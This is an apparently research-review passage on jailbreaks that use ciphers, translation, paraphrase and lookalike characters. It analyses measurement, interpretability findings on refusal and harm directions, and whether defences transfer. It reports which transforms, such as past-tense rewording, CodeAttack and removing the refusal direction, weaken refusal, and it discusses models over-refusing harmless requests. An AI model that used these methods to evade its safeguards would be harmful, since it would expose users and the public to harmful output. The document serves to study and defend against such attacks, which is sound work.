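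The tester should also record how often models refuse harmless prompts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to four small models, replacing ordinary letters with lookalike characters. All four could decode most of the text. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both kinds of prompt, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones. When the prompts used ordinary letters, the two models had distinguished harmful from harmless about equally well. A test with only harmful prompts in lookalike characters would make the two models look similar.

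Models refuse some prompts because they cannot read them. When Zhang and colleagues used a bold mathematical alphabet, Mistral 7B could not decode any of the text and refused every prompt, harmful or harmless. They also tried the attack's instructions around text in ordinary letters. On two of the four models, these instructions did more than the altered characters to stop the model from telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A comprehension test without these instructions could therefore give misleading results about the attack.

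### Judging comprehension from the reply

The alternative is to judge from each reply whether the model understood the request. Shen, Tan and colleagues did an early version of this in *The Language Barrier* (2024) by leaving irrelevant replies out of the harmful rate. GPT-4's harmful rate was then 0–2% in nine high-resource languages and 25–38% in nine low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, 65–82% of replies were relevant.

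Broomfield and colleagues did something similar for harmful requests in a word-substitution code. Some prompts also told the model to reply in a Caesar cipher, so they were not pure surface transforms. Over all single-message prompts, the success rate was 20.2% with that instruction and 21.7% without it. Among prompts the model had understood, the rate was 38.6% with the instruction and 22.9% without it. Once the model understood the request, the prompts with the cipher instruction were the stronger attack, but their added difficulty hid this in the overall rates.

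This method can overstate the conditional rate. A successful answer shows that the model understood the request, but a short refusal may not. One of the examples that Broomfield and colleagues gave their automated judge treats a vague refusal as a failure to understand. If a model understands many requests but refuses them vaguely, those refusals are left out of the calculation and the conditional rate rises. Using harmless questions to measure comprehension separately from the replies to harmful requests avoids this problem.

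Both methods still need a judge that recognises harmful compliance, which seems to be harder than recognising refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated judges with human labels on 185 replies, and both judges agreed with the human labels more often on refusal than on harmful compliance.

### Is the control fair?

However, harmless questions may be easier or harder to decode than harmful ones. Harmful requests may contain rarer words, which a model is more likely to get wrong. They may also be shorter than the control questions, and in the Anthropic study, attacks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more. A model could also recognise a familiar test question from a fragment and recall the answer without decoding the rest.

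Matching the harmless questions to the harmful ones removes much of the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues used harmless prompts on the same themes as the harmful ones, and Ifebi and colleagues replaced only the harmful phrases in each request, keeping its structure and length. Nikolić and colleagues went further. They reworded school mathematics problems to involve something dangerous, then wrote a second version of each with the same arithmetic but about unicorns or magic potions. They kept only the problems that the model could solve in the fantasy version, to exclude any that the odd wording had made unsolvable. Applying a cipher to both versions would be a good test of the objection, provided the model did not refuse the dangerous ones.

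Any remaining mismatch matters more when the model reads the transformed text poorly. Zhang and colleagues' four models scored between 0.88 and 0.98 for decoding the lookalike characters, so their comprehension probably doesn't differ much between harmful and harmless prompts. In the invented example, model A's comprehension is low, and an error of 0.10 in either direction would change its conditional success rate from 40% to 30% or 60%, though both are still above model B's 20%. The mismatch could also be larger in low-resource languages, where a model could know everyday words but not technical ones.

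A control can also support a conclusion without an exact estimate. *SpeechJBB* (2026) compares spoken requests in one language with spoken requests that mix two. Mixing languages worsened comprehension of matched harmless requests, which alone should have lowered the attack success rate. The rate instead rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, so refusal must have weakened by more than enough to offset the loss of comprehension.

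Refusal rates can also change when a model can almost certainly read the prompt. Zhou and colleagues translated either the opening instruction of a request or its harmful content into Spanish and left the rest in English. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points between the two versions, while GPT-5.4-mini's differed by less than two. The Mistral comparison was exploratory, but difficulty with Spanish is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

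### Does risk rise and then fall as models improve?

If comprehension and refusal both improve with capability, the success rate of a cipher attack could rise and then fall as models improve. A weak model can't read the cipher, a stronger one can read it but doesn't recognise the harm, and an even stronger one recognises harm in any form. In an invented example, comprehension rises from 10% to 60% to 95% across these three models, while compliance with understood requests falls from 50% to 40% to 5%. The attack success rate would then go from 5% to 24% and back to about 5%.

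There is reasonable evidence that attacks using transformed text succeed more often when a model can read it. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered some harmful base64 requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one cipher attack produced only gibberish from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but worked on newer models that could use the cipher. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that layered ciphers succeed less often against a given model once they become too complex for it to recover the request.

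Evidence for the fall comes mainly from translation. In the African languages that Akinode and colleagues tested, deflections fell from 44% for GPT-3.5 to 8% for GPT-5.2, so comprehension probably improved greatly. Yet the conditional success rate fell from 68% to 10%, as the later stage of the theory predicts. OpenAI also changed its safety training over those years, however, so greater capability may not be the cause.

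Refusal improved by about the same proportion in every language in the newer GPT models, so the relative gap between languages hardly changed. The conditional rate in the African languages was 1.6 times the English rate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and 1.7 times for GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher conditional rate in the African languages than GPT-4o, a much older model.

For ciphers, the fall remains largely a conjecture, and it would not necessarily end at a low score. A model that reads Morse code perfectly and judges a request only by its meaning would answer harmful requests in Morse code as often as in plain English. Qwen3.5-27B came close to this in the tests by Barmina and colleagues, but it answered far fewer requests in the Caesar cipher. Without harmless prompts in the same cipher for comparison, nobody can tell whether it answered fewer because it recognised the harm or because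 it read the cipher less well.

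## What models' internal activity shows

A model may refuse a harmful request written in cipher because it recognises the harm or because it cannot read the text, and its response can look the same in both cases. Researchers can look for the difference in the internal activity of open models, whose weights anyone can download. They can also alter that activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

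### Directions, probes and steering

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each one. Each of these lists is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction.

To find a direction associated with refusal, researchers usually compare activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins:

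refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

The cosine between two directions measures their similarity. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Researchers can also remove a direction entirely. In two dimensions, removing the direction (1, 0) from the point (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If removing a direction makes the model stop refusing, that direction affects refusal.

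A probe is a classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

### One refusal direction in many languages

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a single direction in the model's internal activity that affects refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too.

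The direction also seems to be much the same in different languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful requests into 13 languages and removed the English refusal direction from models in four families. The models answered far more of the requests in every language. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more even in languages where the models had reliably refused.

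English and Thai refusals therefore seem to depend on the same internal signal. That does not explain why translated attacks succeed, because a translation leaves the refusal direction in place. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English, so the harmful prompts produce a weaker refusal signal. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two groups form tight clusters far apart. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

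| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the clearest separation between harmful and harmless prompts, but among the other languages the separation score does not track compliance. Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still too close to the harmless ones.

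Results for individual prompts support their account better. The activations of harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless cluster and the activations of refused requests. When the researchers shifted the activations of answered requests towards those of refused ones, the models refused nearly all of the requests they had answered before.

### Do different attacks push a model in the same direction?

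The best-known evidence for a common mechanism comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They applied 25 kinds of attack to 352 harmful requests and tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each attack that worked well enough, they calculated an attack direction:

attack direction = average with the attack − average for the same requests without it

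All the attack directions had positive cosines with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then reran prompts that had succeeded while subtracting attack directions, including those of other attacks, from the model's internal activity. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the direction. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left the average at 57% to 71%.

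The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are weaker evidence than they seem, because they could arise even if the attacks had nothing in common except that they differ from plain requests. Every attack direction starts from the same point, the average for the plain requests. If the averages for two attacks and for the plain requests are all equally far apart, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the two attack directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5.

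The steering result has a similar problem, because subtracting an attack direction could stop many attacks that work in different ways. The subtraction moves the activations back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses.

Ball and colleagues' test of Italian illustrates this. Italian translations rarely succeeded on three of the models, yet subtracting the Italian direction still reduced the success of other attacks. Averaging the published figures gives:

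| Model | Requests answered in Italian | Other attacks' success after subtracting the Italian direction | After subtracting a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 4% | 36% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12% | 15% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 1% | 4% | 61% |

On Qwen, translating prompts into Italian almost never worked as an attack, yet the direction derived from Italian prompts stopped nearly all the attacks that did work. Its effect is therefore very unlikely to come from whatever makes Italian prompts succeed. On Vicuna 13B, the Italian direction was less effective than most of the others, so translation may have less in common with the other attacks on that model.

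Ball and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, adding attack directions to plain harmful requests. The models then answered 27% to 93% of the requests, compared with 0% to 19% when the researchers added a random direction instead. The attack directions therefore do weaken refusal. But most of these directions came from role play, demands about the style of the reply and other attacks that add content to the request. The researchers left out base64 and ROT13, and leetspeak succeeded on only 7% to 19% of requests, too few to build a direction from.

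*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in five models under seven attacks, including one that rewrites requests and one that presents them as code to complete. All seven shifted the models' internal activity on harmful prompts towards the region that harmless prompts normally occupy. Here too, different causes could produce the same result.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

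Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five open models on 300 harmful requests, using 35 attack methods, and trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. Probes trained on examples of every attack were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two.

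The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Probes on Mistral's model, which had less safety training, were consistently more accurate. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

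Alternatively, the probes may have learned to recognise which attack was used rather than why it succeeded. On the Mistral model, one role-play attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median attack succeeded 26% of the time. A probe could predict many outcomes correctly just by identifying the role-play prompts. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures overall, but not necessarily within each attack. A probe that relied on this shortcut would fail on an unfamiliar attack even if all attacks succeeded for the same reason.

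When Kirch and colleagues used the probes to guide changes to the activations, they could nearly double the rate of harmful answers or reduce it about as much as extra safety training did. This shows that some of the features the probes learned affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that each attack relies on its own features.

Both sets of results could be right, because Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without an attack, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones. Every attack might move a request away from plain harmful requests in the model's internal activity, even if the features that determine whether it moves far enough for the attack to succeed vary from attack to attack.

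### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might answer a harmful request because it does not represent the request as harmful, or because it does but fails to refuse. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with activations a few tokens later, after the standard markers that end the user's turn.

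When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the earlier position resembled those for other harmful requests, while its activations at the later position resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The earlier activations seem to represent whether a request is harmful, and the later ones whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

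Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed another test to tell them apart. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Models normally answer "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harm direction changed the models' judgement of that request, so they answered "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

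A post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reports that some attacks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal intact. A detector using Qwen2's own harm signal caught 75% of persuasive attack prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%. So persuasion often leaves the harm recognisable from the model's internal activity, at least in Qwen2.

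*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks in this way on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first asks the model to play a chatbot without rules. The second, PAIR, uses another language model to keep rewriting the prompt. The third, CodeAttack, hides the request in a programming task. The table describes Llama's internal activity on successful prompts, measured near the end of the network and before the model starts its reply.

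| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong |
| Harmless request | Weak | Weak |
| Role play | Strong | Weak |
| PAIR | Weak | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Weak | Weak |

The three attacks had clearly different effects. Under role play and PAIR, both signals became strong once the model was writing its harmful answer, apparently too late to stop it. Both rose less under CodeAttack. Qwen showed similar patterns.

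PAIR is the closest of the three to a paraphrase, but it can change what the request asks for. A weak harm signal may be correct for some PAIR prompts because the rewritten request really is milder.

### Does a translation or a code hide the harm?

Ifebi and colleagues looked for the harm signal in translated requests. They trained separate probes for 18 languages on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to distinguish harmful requests from matched harmless ones. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

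For languages with moderate amounts of training text, such as Hindi and Swahili, the probes scored at least 0.85. Qwen2.5-7B still failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili, even though the activations contained enough information to identify the harm. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes scored close to chance in the later layers, so the harm signal seems to disappear there.

So translation can fail in at least two ways, depending on the language. This fits the split between high-resource and low-resource languages in SORRY-Bench.

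The Swahili result may overstate how well the model recognised harm. Each harmless request differed from its harmful partner only in the harmful phrases, so a probe could score well by learning which words appear in each version. The probe also learned from labelled Swahili examples, while the model's refusal training may have included few or no such examples. The harm directions in other languages also differed from the English one, by 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages and by nearly 90 degrees for the lowest-resource ones.

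The same researchers propose that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters destroys the harm signal before refusal can begin. Korean requests in Latin letters did succeed 99% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, but the published measurements of the harm signal cover only ordinary translation, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The nearest evidence on encodings comes from CodeAttack, which left both the harm signal and the refusal signal weak. Chua and colleagues tested this further by training models so that the two signals would rise together. If an attack leaves some harm signal, this training should turn it into a refusal.

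On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6% but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's rate fell from 75% to 14% and CodeAttack's from 42% to 34%. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to CodeAttack leaving little signal for the training to strengthen. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, however, CodeAttack's rate fell from 69% to 24%. A more capable model may detect more of the harm in disguised text, though one comparison cannot establish that.

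### A shared last step

These results might be consistent with each other if attacks all end up weakening the refusal signal, but in different ways. Role play would weaken it directly, whereas translation into Yoruba would remove the harm signal that normally triggers it. This would explain why harm directions vary between languages while one refusal direction works in nearly all of them.

PAIR does not fit this account, because its successful prompts left the refusal signal strong. However, Chua and colleagues measured the signals at layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers, and a refusal signal that late may have less influence on the reply. The harm and refusal directions are easiest to tell apart at that layer. Around layer 12, roughly where Wang and colleagues extracted their refusal directions, the two are nearly the same. Still, PAIR is a reason not to assume that every successful attack weakens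 the refusal signal.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that the different kinds share a core of internal features, and each also has features of its own.

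Different kinds of successful attack will also almost inevitably share some last step. When a model answers a harmful request instead of refusing, the activity that leads most directly to words of refusal should usually be weaker. According to the post on Zhao and colleagues' work, the refusal direction mostly represents this kind of shallow signal. Finding that it is weak whenever an attack succeeds therefore reveals little about why the attack succeeded.

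Even a real shared last step would not make the scores interchangeable. Suppose that a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 0.5, and that

refusal signal = harm signal × strength of the link to refusal.

In this invented example, the link has a strength of 1 in both models:

| Model | Harm signal, slang | Harm signal, Swahili | Harm signal, cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
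| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Model A refuses the slang request and answers the Swahili one, while model B does the opposite. Ranking the models by their slang scores would therefore give the wrong order for Swahili, even though both fail at the same step. Doubling the strength of the link would make both models refuse the slang and Swahili requests. But it would raise the cipher's refusal signal only to 0.2, so both would still answer the cipher request if they could read it.

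### Too few successful ciphers

Researchers need successful attacks to study why attacks succeed, but encoded attacks rarely succeed on small open models. In Kirch and colleagues' tests, the median attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on 2% of requests, or about six of the 300. For the main experiment in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried 30 attack prompts on Llama 2 7B, and four succeeded. They found no significant correlation between the loss of safety-related features and attack success (−0.13), but four successes were too few to detect a moderate one.

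Larger models read encodings better, but their developers often keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot inspect the models' internal activity. Most of the experiments above used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading chatbots. If a model cannot decode base64, it cannot represent the harmful meaning of a base64 prompt, so the lack of a harm signal is not evidence about its refusal training.

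Where in the text researchers measure activations may also matter more for ciphers. Most of these studies use activations from the end of the prompt. A model might decode a short cipher by then, but a longer one only while reasoning or writing its reply. Probes at the end of the prompt would then find no harm signal, even if the model detected the harm a few sentences later. Measurements during the reply, like those of Chua and colleagues, could show whether the model detects the harm too late or not at all.

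Qwen3.5-27B would be a good candidate for such a test because it answers harmful requests written in Morse code almost as often as those in plain English. Researchers could set aside the requests it answers in plain English, then compare the harm and refusal signals for the rest when written in slang, Tamil and Morse code. Harmless requests in each form would serve as a control.

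## Does a defence against one transform protect against the others?

Slang and Tamil scores could be correlated because both attacks exploit one weakness, or because developers fixed two weaknesses with equal care. Training a model against one attack and testing it on the others can help to separate these explanations. If slang, Tamil and Morse code all exploit one weakness, training that repairs it with slang examples should also lower the success rates for Tamil and Morse code. Differences between developers can't explain such a drop, because the experiment compares copies of the same model.

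A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The training might teach the model to refuse anything that resembles the slang in its examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The rate for Tamil prompts would then stay the same even if slang and Tamil exploit the same weakness.

### The ideal experiment

Researchers would train several copies of a model, each against a different transform, and test every copy on all the transforms.

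| Extra refusal training | Slang success | Tamil success | Morse code success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Plain English | 24% | 36% | 19% | 6% |
| Slang | 5% | 33% | 18% | 6% |
| Tamil | 22% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Morse code | 23% | 35% | 3% | 6% |

The plain English row is a control, because any refusal training may make a model stricter overall. Slang training lowers the Tamil rate from 40% to 33%, but plain English training lowers it to 36%, so only three of the seven points come from the slang. If slang training had repaired a weakness shared by all three transforms, the Tamil and Morse code rates would have fallen about as steeply as the slang rate.

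The harmless requests should appear in every form too, to detect a model that refuses everything in Morse code. The researchers should also measure comprehension before and after training, since practice with Morse code might teach the model to read it better.

The closest studies fill in different parts of this grid, but none of them covers paraphrases, translations and encodings together.

### Refusal training on reworded requests

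In the best-known experiment on rewording, Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned harmful requests into questions about the past (*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, 2024). GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no harmful answers to 100 direct requests, but it answered 74 of them when it received up to 20 past-tense versions of each. The past-tense rewording is nearly a pure paraphrase, although a question about history is a slightly different request.

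They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. They also mixed ordinary conversations into the training data in varying proportions.

| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

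The training clearly worked on new requests in the same form. But the versions that stopped the attack almost completely also refused at least a fifth of harmless requests on similar topics, so some of the protection probably came from refusing more requests in general. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the trained models on other transforms, so their results don't show whether the protection extends to them.

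Their comparison of untrained models gives a hint about those cells. An older kind of attack adds a string of odd characters, found by automated search, to the end of a request. It succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Under the same judge, past-tense questions succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. Whatever made GPT-4o safer against the strings did not protect it from rewording. R2D2, a model trained specifically against such strings, answered 98% of the past-tense requests, the highest rate among the eight models in the main test, though it already answered 23% of direct requests.

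*PAST2HARM* (2026) attributes the success of past-tense attacks to training data in which most harmful requests are in the present tense. If so, a model could be vulnerable to every grammatical form that its refusal training missed. But future-tense questions were less successful than past-tense ones on all eight models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as more benign. If models do treat them that way, they are misjudging intent, as o3 seems to have done with the pyrotechnic charge, and training on more tenses might not prevent the same mistake with other transforms.

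### Safety training in one language

The nearest thing to a complete grid covers translation only. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal direction other developers had removed. It answered 59% of harmful requests on average across 12 European languages. The researchers trained a separate copy in each language to prefer refusals to harmful answers, using about 2,900 examples, and tested every copy in all 12. These are the attack success rates for four of the languages:

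| Training language | English | French | Polish | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 49.7% | 79.0% | 53.9% |
| English | 0.9% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 19.6% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 12.3% | 33.0% | 8.1% |

In the full grid, training in any language lowered the attack success rate in every other language. English training even protected Latvian slightly better than Latvian training did. Latvian training transferred less well, leaving an average success rate of 22.0% in the other 11 languages, compared with 2.7% after English training. Llama is presumably much better at English than Latvian, so it may have learned more from the English examples about which requests to refuse.

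This is weaker evidence for a single weakness than it seems, because the models started with their refusal direction removed. Wang and colleagues had found that one refusal direction works in many languages. Removing it creates an artificial weakness that all 12 languages share, so restoring refusal in one language should help in the others. The gaps that remain in an ordinary model after safety training may be more specific. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested general knowledge and everyday writing, but not whether the models refused harmless requests that look harmful. A model that had simply become stricter would produce a similar grid.

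Transfer was less complete on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. English training alone reduced the average success rate in six lower-resource languages from 68.7% to 9.1%, whereas training in all 12 languages reduced it to 0.8%. In Slovenian, English training left a rate of 19.8%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough, which is fair for the 70B model, but on the 8B model English training did slightly better than training in all 12 languages. English training also produced most of the improvement on the 70B model, though the rest seems to have needed examples in the language itself.

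*How I Aligned Your Model* avoids the artificial starting point by training ordinary released models. The training data covered English and 43 other languages, and the tests included 16 languages absent from it. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, and the share of matched harmless non-English requests that the models refused.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 untrained languages | Harmless requests refused |
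|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

In Apertus and Llama, protection spread to the untrained languages with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests, so a general tendency to refuse more is unlikely to explain the spread, though it could explain part of the change in Olmo. Some of the untrained languages are closely related to trained ones, as Bosnian is to Croatian, but Llama's rate also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives.

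This is the best evidence here that many translations share a weakness. However, the training data also included paraphrases and jailbreak templates, so the result does not isolate the effect of translation. There was also one exception: the attack success rate against Olmo in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was among the trained languages. Perhaps the training improved Olmo's Amharic enough for it to give answers it could not have written before.

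Other recent results are less encouraging. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested models after safety training in high-resource languages alone. In one multilingual test, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on Gemma 2 9B and 5.9% on Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.4% in another. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), attacks on Qwen3-8B after standard safety training succeeded about 95% of the time in one low-resource language, but less than 19% of the time in most of the others. A gap like that would make sense in a language such as Yoruba or Zulu, where Ifebi and colleagues found little harm signal for training to strengthen.

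### Training on some attacks and testing on others

Several defences hold up against attacks that were absent from their training. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and learned to strengthen or weaken some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They trained the defence on plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks, one kind of automatically generated string and harmless requests, then tested it on nine kinds of attack, six of which were absent from the training data.

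With 120 training examples, the share of attack prompts that OpenChat 3.5 rejected rose from 43% to 97%, while refusals of harmless requests with alarming content rose only from 4.0% to 7.6%. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data, the model rejected 99.6% of attack prompts but responded properly to only 10.8% of ordinary harmless requests. A comparison based only on attack success rates would have ranked ordinary fine-tuning first.

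*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a defence that aims more directly at a common weakness by training a model so that its internal activity on an attack prompt resembles its activity on a plain request. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attack templates from 62.6% to zero. The researchers then trained an attacking model from scratch against each defended model. The attacker's success rate was 100% against the original Qwen3-8B and zero against the defended version.

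Neither study reports separate rates for pure paraphrases, translations and encodings. The attacks in the first study seem to be mostly templates and added strings, which leave the harmful request readable in English. A defence against some of these attacks could easily protect against the others and still fail against a cipher. Chua and colleagues' training similarly did little to protect small models against requests hidden in code.

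### Making a model weaker on purpose

Researchers have also run the reverse experiment, training a model to comply with harmful requests and measuring how far the damage spreads. In an early example, *Shadow Alignment* (2023), this training in English alone raised the share of unsafe answers from 19.0% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 92.5% in French.

So refusals in the three languages depend on something in common. But this doesn't show that translated attacks normally exploit the same weakness, because training that destroys refusal altogether exposes a model to every transform, including any it had resisted for separate reasons.

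A model can also learn a weakness that is mostly limited to one form of prompt. Murphy and colleagues trained GPT-4 to comply with one competing-objectives attack and found that its responses to plain harmful requests hardly changed. The new weakness appeared mainly when the prompt contained the attack's wording, probably because all the harmful training examples had contained it. Murphy and colleagues created this weakness deliberately, and ordinary weaknesses may be broader.

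In these experiments, no model was trained on one type of attack and tested on another, so it is unclear whether a model that learns to comply with a cipher attack also becomes more compliant in, say, Zulu. The experiments did measure how much the result of training varies between types. These figures are for GPT-4 at one stage of training, and the overall score follows the StrongREJECT rubric.

| Harmful training examples | Refused | Convincingness (1 to 5) | Overall score |
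|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 95% | 4.4 | 0.03 |
| Cipher attack | 53% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Competing-objectives attack | 52% | 4.0 | 0.36 |

The cipher and competing-objectives models refused about equally often, but the competing-objectives model had a much higher overall score because its answers were better. Someone who saw only the overall scores might wrongly conclude that competing objectives weakened refusal more. The cipher attack also encoded the reply rather than the request, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 could read an encoded prompt.

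### Filters around the model

Most of these experiments tested a model on its own. A company's chatbot often has other safeguards, such as an input filter that blocks suspicious prompts and an output filter that blocks harmful replies. The attack success rate then describes the whole system:

success = P(prompt passes the input filter) × P(harmful answer, given that the prompt passes) × P(answer passes the output filter)

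A transform can change any of these probabilities. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, the input filters blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. Past-tense requests therefore reached the model more than three times as often, before its refusal training had any effect.

Filters can also make separate weaknesses look like one. Suppose attack prompts succeed 30% of the time in slang, 20% in Tamil and 10% in Morse code, and the model always answers in English. If the company adds an output filter that catches 80% of harmful answers, the rates fall to 6%, 4% and 2%. They fall together, as they would if the company had repaired a single weakness, but the model is as willing to answer as before. An input filter that blocks anything resembling Morse code would have the opposite effect, because it would lower only the Morse code rate even if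 all three transforms exploited the same weakness in the model.

Counting how many prompts get past each layer of a defence helps answer this question. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a layered defence for a small model, ChatGLM3-6B. Part of its input filter compares prompts with a database of known attacks. The researchers reworded 1,440 attack prompts so that they no longer closely matched those in the database.

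| Prompts | Passed the whole input filter | Succeeded against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Reworded | 3.3% | 1.4% |

Of the prompts that passed the filter, about 71% of the originals succeeded, compared with 42% of the reworded ones. Rewording helped the prompts get past the database but made them less effective against both the rest of the filter and the model, which a single success rate would not show.

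The choice of defence also affects which attacks look dangerous. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of two defences was vulnerable to encoding and the other to variation in the prompt.

### What a red-teaming challenge can add

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 students to red-team Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, by attacking it to find its weaknesses. The students chose their own techniques, and the researchers sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations into seven families of attack.

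Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the attack families, with 13 successes in 139 conversations (9.4%). The highest was 17.2%, for a family the researchers call data poisoning, in which the attacker gradually fills the conversation with misleading or harmful material. Students who used no particular technique succeeded 6.4% of the time, but the samples are too small to show a real difference between that rate and 9.4%.

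The encoding and obfuscation family includes rewordings and low-resource languages as well as base64, so its 9.4% is an average over all three kinds of surface transform. Many conversations combined several techniques and count towards more than one family. A small model may also fail to read some of the encoded prompts.

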